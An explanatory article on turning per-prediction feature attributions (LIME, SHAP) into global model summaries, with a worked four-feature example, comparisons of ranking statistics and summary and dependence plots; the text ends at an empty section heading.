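# Turning Per-Prediction Feature Attributions into Global Summaries of a Black-Box Model

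## What is an attribution matrix?

An attribution matrix is a table that explains many predictions of a machine learning model, with one row per prediction and one column per input, or feature. A feature attribution method produces each row by dividing one prediction among the features. For a model that estimates a patient's risk of death, it might assign +0.4 to age and −0.1 to blood pressure. Each signed number is an attribution, and each row is a local explanation. People use these methods when the model is a black box, meaning that its internal workings (thousands of decision trees, say) are too complex to read and they have to study it through its inputs and outputs. They can then use the matrix to build global summaries, which are statements about the model over a whole population of inputs.

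Summaries are needed partly because there are too many attributions to read one by one. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a mortality model on data from 14,407 people with 79 features each. Explaining the prediction for every person produces more than 1.1 million attributions.

Reading a few explanations of single predictions does not reveal much about the model as a whole either. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish trust in a prediction from trust in a model, and point out that a feature can matter a great deal near one input and very little overall. A company about to launch a product needs trust in the model. Kim and Seo (2017), in *Human Understandable Explanation Extraction for Black-box Classification Models Based on Matrix Factorization*, worked on this problem at Samsung, where one of their test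 cases was a model that diagnoses faults in a mobile phone network. They argue that explanations of single diagnoses are not enough to inspect the model's characteristics before launch.

### Three questions about a feature

Someone who asks which features are important may want to know which ones the model uses, which make it accurate, or which matter in the world. A feature can be important in one of these senses but not in another. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several kinds of relevance by stating when a feature has none, and constructs small examples in which the definitions give different answers.

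In one of these cases, a cause X affects an outcome Y only through an intermediate M. A model whose only input is M can predict Y perfectly. It does not use X, and adding X would not improve its accuracy, yet changing X in the world changes Y. In another case, two features are exact copies of each other and the model averages them. The model uses both, but a modeller could drop either one and refit without losing accuracy.

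Attributions for a model's output show which features the model uses. They are calculated without the true outcomes, so a model that has learned only noise can still have a matrix full of large numbers. A feature's contribution to accuracy has to be measured separately. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines a feature's importance by how much it reduces prediction error. It distinguishes between the predictive power that a particular model gets from a feature and the power that the best possible model could get. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average size of a feature's attributions is on the scale of predictions, whereas error-based measures are on the scale of the loss.

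Many users care more about the world than about the model. Scientists often have no direct description of the process that generated their data, so they analyse a predictive model as a surrogate for it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) examines this practice. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that would fit a somewhat different model to each new sample, and to the true relationship in the population. A single attribution matrix describes one fitted model, so conclusions about the underlying process need further support.

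### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the black box around one input. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME deletes random subsets of the words and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many words the linear model can include. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models simple enough that the features they used were known, with at most ten for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. The linear model is only meant to hold near the input, and it may not fit well even there if the black box is strongly curved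 in that region.

### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. With every feature hidden, the expected output is simply the model's mean. Revealing the features one at a time moves the expectation, step by step, from that mean to the actual prediction, and each step counts towards the feature just revealed. Because the size of a step can depend on what is already known, the SHAP value averages it over all possible orders:

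φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

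The steps in any order add up to the same total, so the SHAP values for a prediction always sum to the output minus the mean output. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to do so under its usual settings. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values combine this property with two more: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same, whatever the other inputs. They also developed KernelSHAP, a LIME-style regression that weights the altered copies so that its coefficients are Shapley values.

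Each extra feature doubles the number of sets the exact formula has to evaluate, so 79 features give about 6 × 10²³ sets. KernelSHAP therefore uses only a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster way to compute the exact values, which made it practical to explain whole datasets.

### Two ways to hide a feature

Most models need a value for every input, so "hiding" a feature really means filling it in with plausible values and averaging the outputs. The values come from a sample known as the background data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set out the two usual definitions of v(S), where xₛ stands for the known values and X₋ₛ for the hidden features:

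- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]. The hidden features follow their overall distribution, whatever the known values are.
- Observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]. The hidden features follow their distribution among cases that share the known values.

The definitions agree when the features are independent, but can give very different results when features are correlated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a linear model of five-year mortality, trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gave BMI zero credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

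Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In a test on loan applications, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest attributions. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, which makes sense because changing an input that the model ignores cannot change its output.

The observational version did better in a test of finding the features that determine an outcome. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group. This is useful for deciding which genes to test next, but it is not evidence that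 the method can distinguish a cause from a feature that is merely correlated with it.

The interventional version is more common, mainly because sampling from the conditional distribution is hard. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable. Under this assumption, the model has to process combinations of values that may never occur in reality. The name "interventional" can also mislead readers into a causal interpretation, because it refers only to intervening on the model's inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about the data-generating process that people rarely state.

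### From single explanations to a matrix

Tables like this existed before the term "attribution matrix". Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, built one for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When a case passes a split in a tree, the share of training cases in a given class changes, and their method credits that change to the feature used for the split. They demonstrated it on ten irises and a forest of two trees. For the first flower, sepal width gets 0.125, petal length gets −0.625 and the other two measurements get 0. Added to a starting value of 0.5, these give a predicted probability of 0 that the flower is a virginica.

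Ribeiro and colleagues collected the absolute values of LIME's coefficients in an "explanation matrix", which they used to pick a few representative predictions for a person to read. Kim and Seo introduced the term "contribution matrix" for a table of signed LIME coefficients, with features as rows and predictions as columns. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka used the same term in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018). "Attribution matrix" is another name for this table, which can also be laid out with predictions as rows.

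Every entry in a SHAP matrix is in the units of the model's output, so columns are comparable even when the original features are not, as with age in years and weight in kilograms. The values therefore depend on which output someone chose to explain, such as a probability or its log odds. They also depend on the method and the background data, and Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such choices alongside the attributions.

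### A four-feature example

A small model makes it possible to work out a whole matrix by hand. It has four independent features, A, B, C and D, which take the values 0 or 1. A, C and D equal 1 half the time, and B equals 1 in 5% of cases. The model is:

f = 2A + 10B + 4(C − ½)(D − ½)

A has a modest effect everywhere, while B has a large but rare effect. C and D interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The last term is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. The mean output is 2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 + 0 = 1.5.

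The dataset has 800 rows, 100 for each combination of A, C and D. In each group of 100, five rows have B = 1. The features are exactly independent in these rows, so the rows can also serve as background data, and both versions of SHAP give the same result.

Shapley values are linear, so we can calculate them separately for each term of the model. For a linear term with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. A therefore gets 2(A − 0.5), which is +1 when A = 1 and −1 when A = 0. B gets 10(B − 0.05), which is 9.5 when B = 1 and −0.5 when B = 0.

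C and D share the interaction term equally. If C is revealed before D, D − ½ still averages to zero, so the expected output does not change. If C is revealed after D, the expected output changes by the full +1 or −1. D comes before C in half of the 24 possible orders, so C gets half of the term, +0.5 or −0.5. The same argument applies to D.

As a check, the row with A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1 has attributions of 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. They sum to 1.5, and adding the mean output of 1.5 gives 3, which is what the formula for f returns. The full matrix contains only eight distinct rows:

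| A | B | C and D | Number of rows | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Attribution of C | Attribution of D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | equal | 190 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | different | 190 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | equal | 190 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | different | 190 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | equal | 10 | −1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
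| 0 | 1 | different | 10 | −1 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | equal | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | different | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 11 |

The model outputs 1 for 380 rows. In half of them, A pulls the output down while C and D push it up, and in the other half the reverse happens. You couldn't see this from the predictions alone. B's attribution is −0.5 in the 760 rows where B = 0, because SHAP compares each case with the average, which includes a few cases with B = 1.

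To see why the choice between the two versions of SHAP matters, suppose we add a fifth feature, E, that always equals A and that the model ignores. Interventional SHAP gives E zero and leaves A at ±1. Under observational SHAP, revealing either feature also reveals the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over the possible orders, A and E get ±0.5 each.

There are several ways to summarise a model from a matrix like this. The simplest is to reduce each column to a single number, such as the average size of its entries. Plotting a column keeps the individual values visible, and Lundberg and colleagues plot them against the feature's own values to show how its effect varies. Analysts can also group rows with similar attributions, which in the example could separate the 40 cases with B = 1 from the other 760. Or they can fit a simpler description to the matrix,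 such as the short rules extracted by Kim and Seo and by Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka.

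## How are attributions averaged into a ranking of features?

The standard way to rank features is by mean absolute attribution. You take one column of the attribution matrix, drop the minus signs and average the entries:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j for prediction i, and n is the number of predictions. The score, like the attributions, is in the units of the model's output. For a model that estimates house prices, a score of $5,000 means that the feature moves a prediction up or down by $5,000 on average.

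In the four-feature example, A's attribution is +1 or −1 in every row, so A scores 1.00. B's attribution is 9.5 in 40 rows and −0.5 in the other 760, which gives (40 × 9.5 + 760 × 0.5) / 800 = 0.95. C and D score 0.50 each. A therefore ranks first, although B's 9.5 is by far the largest attribution for any single prediction.

### Why signed averages cancel

Averaging the signed attributions would not produce a useful ranking. In the example, all four columns average to zero. B's 40 large positive values add up to 380, and its 760 small negative values add up to −380.

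Signed SHAP values tend to cancel when averaged over cases because they measure departures from the model's mean output. In observational SHAP, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Its average over all cases is the model's mean output, whichever features S contains. Revealing one more feature therefore leaves that average unchanged, so each feature's SHAP values average to zero. The same is true of interventional SHAP if the features are independent. If they are correlated, individual features can have nonzero averages, but those averages still sum to zero across features. All of this assumes that the explained cases and the background data come from the same population.

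A signed average can still be informative when taken over only part of the population. Among the 40 cases with B = 1, B's average attribution is 9.5, which correctly shows that B raises the output in those cases.

### Effect size and frequency

The mean absolute attribution combines the size of an effect with how often it occurs. For an independent feature that takes the values 0 or 1 and has its own term in the model, the score is 2|b|p(1 − p), where b is the coefficient and p is the share of cases in which the feature equals 1. Feature A, with a coefficient of 2 and a share of 50%, scores 1, and feature B, with a coefficient of 10 and a share of 5%, scores almost the same, 0.95.

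Under this formula, the ranking depends on the population as well as the model. If B equalled 1 in 6% of cases instead of 5%, its score would be 1.13 and it would overtake A, with no change to the model.

The 760 rows in which B = 0 contribute only 0.5 each, but together they make up half of B's score. The other half comes from the 40 rows in which B has its large effect.

### Other ways to summarise a column

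In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) name the mean absolute attribution and the mean squared attribution as the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into a global score. In the four-feature example, these two scores rank different features first. The table also includes three other statistics calculated from the same columns.

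| Statistic | A | B | C | D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | How much does the feature contribute to a prediction on average? |
| Mean squared attribution | 1.00 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much does it contribute if large contributions count for more? |
| Largest absolute attribution | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much can it contribute to a single prediction? |
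| Range (highest minus lowest) | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | How far apart are its effects on different cases? |
| Share of rows in which it ranks first | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | For how many predictions is it the biggest factor? |

A comes first in two of these rankings and B in three. A matters most to someone who wants to know what drives the typical prediction, while B is the better starting point for checking whether any input can drastically change the output.

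When features are independent and do not interact, a feature's mean squared attribution is the variance it contributes to the output. In the example, B accounts for 4.75 of the total variance of 6.75, and A for 1. This does not hold for C and D, because they interact. Their joint term has a variance of 1, but their mean squared attributions are 0.25 each, which add up to only half of that variance.

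Software usually offers the mean absolute value first. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines global importance as the mean absolute SHAP value, and Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* describes the same calculation over all rows of the evaluation data. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists three options for SageMaker Clarify: the mean absolute value, the mean squared value and the median. (Clarify has since closed to new customers, according to AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*.) The median is an odd choice for ranking because it keeps the signs. In the example, it would give A, C and D a score of 0 and B a score of −0.5, so the feature that matters most in 95% of rows would appear not to matter.

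The SHAP package also sorts features by mean absolute value in its dot plots, which show one dot for every prediction. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, this order emphasises broad average effects over rare but large ones. Users looking for large effects on individuals can sort by the largest absolute value instead.

### Words that appear in few documents

Rare features are especially common in text, where most words are missing from most documents. To pick their representative predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues scored each word by the square root of its summed absolute attributions:

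I_LIME = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

Wᵢⱼ is the attribution of word j in document i, and it is zero if the word is not in the explanation. LIME's score ranks words in the same order as their mean absolute attribution over all documents, because neither taking the square root nor dividing the sum by the number of documents changes the order.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, identify two assumptions behind this score. The first is that a larger attribution means a larger effect on the model's predictions. This is plausible within one document but less so between documents, because the size of LIME's weights depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the prediction it is approximating. The second is that words matter more if they occur more often. "The" and "and" can therefore rank highly, since their small attributions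 add up over many documents.

Van der Linden and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One is to average over only the documents in which the word has an attribution:

I_avg = Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| / (number of documents with Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0)

A word no longer ranks higher just because it is common. However, this average is a good summary only if a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If "goal" is decisive in posts about hockey but irrelevant in posts about religion, the religious posts will lower its score.

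The other alternative gives more weight to words that point to a single class. For each word, it first calculates LIME's score separately within each predicted class, then rescales these scores into shares that sum to 1. The entropy of the shares measures how widely the word's influence is spread:

Hⱼ = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj

Here p_cj is the share of word j's importance that falls in class c. Finally, the method multiplies LIME's original score by a weight between 0 and 1:

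I_H = [ 1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ] × I_LIME

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. Suppose one word influences only one of 20 classes and another influences all 20 equally. The first word gets a weight of 1 and the second gets 0. A word that influences two classes equally then gets 0.77.

This method assumes that the important words are those that distinguish one class from the rest. It still needs LIME's score as a multiplier, because a word that occurs only once always has an entropy of zero, however little it affects the prediction. Frequency therefore still counts.

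In the four-feature example, averaging over occurrences would rank B well above A, at 9.5 against 1, if we count only the rows in which each feature equals 1. We need this restriction to apply the formula to SHAP values because SHAP gives B a value of −0.5 even when B = 0, whereas LIME gives no attribution to a word that is absent from a document.

### The word-removal test

To compare the three scores, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from documents and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They took the words in each document in order of their global rank, starting with the highest. After each deletion, they recorded the fall in the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. For up to K deletions, the result is:

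AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × average over documents of Σₖ [ f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ) ]

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, f is the probability of the original class, x⁰ is the full document, and xᵏ is the document without its k highest-ranked words. A good ranking should produce a high value and a steep rise over the first few deletions. The baseline is the average result of five runs in which words were deleted at random.

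The test covered two tasks. In the first, a neural network with 85% accuracy labelled sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp as positive or negative. The dataset contained 3,000 sentences, and the test removed up to 20 words from each. The second task used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 online posts on 20 topics. Another network identified the topic with about 75% accuracy, and the test removed up to 50 words per post.

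Deleting words in order of LIME's score was only slightly better than deleting them at random on both tasks. LIME's curve was no steeper than the random one at the start, so deleting its top-ranked words had no more effect than deleting random words. The two alternatives, the average over occurrences and the entropy-weighted score, did clearly better. The average was slightly better of the two on the sentences, and the entropy-weighted score was better by a larger margin on the newsgroup posts.

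Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so every explanation covers both. Each explanation covers only the predicted class when there are 20, so a word that matters for one topic gets low attributions in posts on other topics, which lowers its average.

In plots of the top ten words for eight of the topics, LIME's score gave high ranks to punctuation and common words as well as distinctive ones. The entropy-weighted score gave high ranks to distinctive words that formed separate clusters for most of the topics.

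The test's design favours averaging a word's attributions over its occurrences rather than totalling them over the whole collection. It only compares words present in the same document, so it does not reward a ranking for identifying words that affect many documents. LIME's poor result is still surprising, since even a ranking that overrates common words should place some of the influential ones early. But the test covered only one network per task and only LIME attributions, so it does not establish which score would be best for SHAP values or for other data.

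### Rare features in a table of SHAP values

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) encountered a similar problem with SHAP. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* studies reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a small neural network to predict how likely a reward model was to favour the response a person had chosen from a pair, then calculated SHAP values for this network.

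One of its inputs recorded whether a response had violated a safety policy. The two responses differed on this feature in only 0.57% of pairs, so its mean absolute SHAP value rounded to 0.00. In those pairs, however, it was often one of the most influential features. Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that the mean absolute value was unsuitable for rarely active features.

They added a statistic called the harmonic mean rank. In each row, they ranked the features by absolute attribution, with 1 as the highest rank. For each feature, they then took the harmonic mean of its ranks over the rows in which it was active:

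harmonic mean rank = m / Σᵢ (1 / rankᵢⱼ)

Here m is the number of those rows. For pairs in the reward model's training data, the safety feature scored 2.83 and the strength of the person's preference scored 1.51. Preference strength was active in every pair and had a mean absolute value of 0.35.

The harmonic mean gives most weight to a feature's best ranks, so a score of 2.83 does not mean that the feature usually ranked about third. A feature that ranks first in half of the rows and fiftieth in the other half scores about 2, although its ordinary average rank is 25.5. The harmonic mean is good for detecting features that sometimes dominate a prediction, but it can make their influence look more consistent than it is.

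### Direction

A ranking by absolute values does not show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. Verhoeven and colleagues determined this by calculating the correlation between a feature's attributions and its values. In the four-feature example, the correlation is 1 for A and B, because higher values always bring higher attributions. It is 0 for C and D. C raises the output when D = 1 and lowers it when D = 0, so it has no overall direction despite its importance score of 0.50.

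*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) uses a model without interactions to prove that a feature can be important without having an overall linear direction. The model adds a squared term in one feature to a linear term in another. Positive and negative values of the squared feature have the same effect on the output when they are the same size. If that feature is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best-fitting straight line through its effect is therefore flat, even though its mean absolute attribution can be arbitrarily large.

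One proposed method supplements the ranking with a linear model. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits the linear model to the black box's outputs using only those features. A table lists each feature's importance next to its coefficient, with a confidence interval. It also shows how much of the variation in the outputs the linear model reproduces, and how much the coefficients change when recalculated on resampled data.

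Applied to all four features of the example, the method would give standardised coefficients of about 0.38 for A, 0.84 for B, and zero for C and D. B's coefficient is more than twice as large as A's, even though A has the higher mean absolute attribution. The linear model would account for 85% of the variance in the output. The other 15% comes from the interaction between C and D, but a reader could tell from the table only that some variance was unexplained, not where it came from.

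### Ranking groups of features

Analysts can also rank groups of related features. For each row, Verhoeven and colleagues summed the attributions within each group, then took the absolute value of each sum and averaged these values across rows. On one dataset, the most important group, with a score of 0.47, consisted of the features indicating which of 21 chatbots had written each response.

The order of these steps matters. In the four-feature example, A and C have mean absolute attributions of 1.00 and 0.50, which add up to 1.50, but the mean absolute attribution of the pair is only 1.00. The two features push in opposite directions in half of the rows, so their combined attribution has a size of 0.5 in those rows and 1.5 in the rest. C and D always push in the same direction, so their scores add up, and the pair ties with A for first place. The ranking of single features doesn't show this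 tie because it splits the credit for the interaction between C and D.

Merging features is useful when several columns represent one underlying quantity. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) used extra columns to mark missing values and merged their SHAP contributions with those of the original features.

### Four rankings of two real models

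In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) investigated how much the choice of statistic matters for models trained on real data. They trained one model on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and another on NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict the risk of death.

The features of each model were ranked by four statistics: the mean absolute attribution, the range of attributions, the "typical range", and the share of cases in which a feature was among the top three. The typical range is the difference between a feature's 95th and 5th percentile attributions, so a few extreme cases don't determine it.

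Age came first by mean absolute attribution in both models, but the ranks of other features changed a lot depending on the measure used. In the income model, capital loss was eighth by mean absolute attribution and second by range. A few people had unusually high capital losses, which had a large effect on their predictions. Okeson and colleagues point out that such values could be errors in the data or a real phenomenon, so a developer would need to check.

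Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Like B in the four-feature example, capital gain has a high average because its effects are large for a minority.

In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. This suggests that the white cell count affects a substantial group of people, while the red cell count may matter a great deal for only a handful. However, the typical range's cut-off is arbitrary and can hide a whole group. In the four-feature example, the rows with B = 1 are exactly the top 5%, so B's typical range is close to zero.

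### How developers used the rankings

Okeson and colleagues began by interviewing ten developers in summer 2020. All had experience with interpretability tools, nine of them with SHAP. The interviews were not specifically about global rankings, but all ten developers used rankings by mean absolute attribution. They used them to get an overall impression of a model, check that its top features were plausible, choose features to examine more closely, and explain the model to colleagues. They also knew these rankings had weaknesses. One called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some mentioned that it could miss rare features with large effects.

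Seven of the ten took part in a second interview of about an hour. Three worked with the health model and four with the income model. Each first saw a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual attributions, then a notebook that added the other three rankings. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and what they would do next to debug it.

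Three developers looked for features that ranked highly on every list, which made them more confident that those features mattered. Five looked for disagreements between the lists and tried to explain them. One noticed that capital gain ranked high by mean absolute attribution but not by how often it was in the top three, and traced this to outliers in the data. Another looked into diastolic blood pressure after seeing how often it was in the top three, and found patients with readings below 20. Such readings are implausible, so the developer suspected missing or wrongly entered values.

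Seeing several rankings also made the developers less sure of their first answers. With the usual ranking, most had described the model in terms of a few top features. Afterwards, one said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on each feature's importance, and another was no longer sure which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because they thought the developers had been overconfident at first. The dot plots in the first notebook already showed the same information about the distribution of attributions, but had not prompted the same doubts.

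The study can't show that the developers gained a more accurate understanding. Nobody scored their answers, and everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the new insights could have come from spending longer with the model. All seven were experienced users, and Okeson and colleagues caution against generalising from such a small group. The blood pressure readings are stronger evidence, because anyone can check whether they are in the data.

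### Is one ranking enough?

The main argument for a single ranking is that it saves time. The developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long, and one said that people in industry are frequently "strapped for time". A model can have hundreds or thousands of features, too many to plot and compare one by one. The mean absolute attribution is a reasonable place to start when checking that a model relies mostly on sensible inputs, or when choosing ten features for closer study.

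The broad order may also stay similar when the attribution method changes. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared rankings by mean absolute contribution across different methods on five datasets and found average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. This supports using the ranking for a first look, but it doesn't show whether the average overlooks rare effects, because every method used the same kind of average.

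Scientists often use the ranking to shorten a long list of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected ten papers from 2022 to 2024 that used mean absolute SHAP values, in fields from medicine to materials science. In one study, researchers picked 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age, and in another, they chose four of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants to examine more closely. Researchers often mentioned that low-ranked features could be discarded, but were cautious about discarding them.

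More recent work does much the same. The lipid nanoparticle study calculated mean absolute SHAP values on held-out data for three models and combined them into a consensus ranking. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which presents a detector for AI-written peer reviews, uses the same score and produces charts for journal editors and other non-technical readers. Kim and colleagues still describe ranking features by attribution size as the common format for global SHAP explanations.

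Some authors now treat the ranking as only a first step. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), a study of faults in Scania trucks, describes the ranking as a basic overview and uses dot plots for more detail. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend dot plots to clinical researchers who want to know which variables matter most, along with importance scores that do not use attributions. They warn that an importance score alone does not show the direction of a variable's effect, the values at which the effect begins or how the variable interacts with others.

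A single ranking is least suitable for finding faults or unfair treatment, because an average over the whole population can hide a large effect on a small group, such as older patients. The SHAP package can calculate separate scores for groups such as men and women, but this only helps if the analyst already suspects which groups differ. Sorting features by their largest absolute attribution does not require such a guess, and it takes one extra line of code once the attribution matrix exists. Any feature that ranks much higher in this order than in the average is worth investigating.

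## What do plots of every attribution show that averages hide?

A SHAP summary plot shows the individual attributions behind each feature's average. Each feature has a row, and every prediction adds one dot to each row. A dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value in that case, usually from blue for low to red for high. Dots with similar attributions pile up, so a thick part of a row represents many cases.

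In the four-feature example, A and B have almost the same mean absolute attribution, but their rows look very different. A's row has 400 blue dots at −1 and 400 red dots at +1. B's has 760 blue dots at −0.5 and 40 red dots at +9.5. C's has 400 dots at −0.5 and 400 at +0.5, and each group is half blue and half red because C has no overall direction.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced this plot, along with the SHAP dependence plot and SHAP interaction values. A year later, Lundberg and colleagues applied all three to larger medical models.

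### Rare risks in the mortality model

The mortality model predicts the logarithm of a person's hazard, or rate of dying, relative to others. In its summary plot, age has the largest effect and sex the second largest. Being a man rather than a woman adds about 0.6 to the output, which multiplies the hazard by about 1.8. Seven extra years of age have the same effect.

Many of the medical measurements have a long tail of dots stretching to the right, toward higher predicted risk, but none has a long tail to the left. Blood protein, for example, has a low average importance, but very high levels greatly increase the predicted risk of a few people. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long.

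B has the same kind of tail in the four-feature example. Because B is nearly always 0, the mean output is close to the output when B = 0. A case with B = 0 therefore falls only slightly below the mean, while a case with B = 1 rises far above it. A rare measurement that greatly reduced the predicted risk would have a long tail to the left, but the mortality model has no such feature.

### Dependence plots

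A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. Each case is a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If the attribution depends only on the feature's own value, all dots at the same value have the same height. Vertical spread means the same value had different effects in different cases, usually because the feature interacts with another one.

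In the example, the plot for A has no vertical spread at either value of A. Every case with A = 0 is at −1 and every case with A = 1 is at +1. The plot for C has dots at both −0.5 and +0.5 above each value of C. Colouring the dots by D shows why. When C = 1, the cases with D = 1 are at +0.5 and those with D = 0 are at −0.5. When C = 0, the order is reversed.

In the mortality model, the risk from systolic blood pressure begins to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, which matches earlier medical findings. But the dots spread out at high pressures. A reading of 180 adds from 0.2 to 0.6 to the log hazard, which multiplies the hazard by 1.2 to 1.8. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age and found that age explained most of the spread, because the model adds more risk for high blood pressure in younger people than in older ones.

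With observational SHAP, correlation can also cause spread. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature A and ignores feature E, which usually equals A. When the two match, knowing E gives a good estimate of A, so A gets less credit than when they differ. The dots for A therefore spread out even though the model contains no interaction.

### Comparison with partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot is an older way to show a feature's effect. It sets the feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

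PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of row i)

For C, the result is 1.5 whether C is 0 or 1, so the plot is a flat line. Averaging C's SHAP values at each value of C also gives a flat line, at zero. Someone who saw only these lines would conclude that C has no effect, although changing C always changes the output by 2. The dependence plot reveals this effect because it keeps the individual dots.

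The two kinds of plot have the same shape when a feature has no interactions. For A, partial dependence rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the SHAP values rise from −1 to +1, so the lines differ only by the mean output of 1.5. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves that the two plots are parallel for any feature without interactions in a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The paper illustrates this with synthetic insurance claims by workers. One model could use gender and the date of the accident only additively, while the other features were free to interact. The SHAP plots for gender and date were exactly parallel to their partial dependence plots, while those for the other features had vertical scatter.

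Reducing each feature to a single curve can lose a lot of information in real models too. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, added up one curve per feature and measured how well the total reproduced a neural network's outputs. Curves made from SHAP values had less error than partial dependence curves on two of five datasets, more on two, and the same on one. Curves fitted directly to the network's outputs were the most accurate on all five. But no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce an interaction such as the one between C and D.

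### SHAP interaction values

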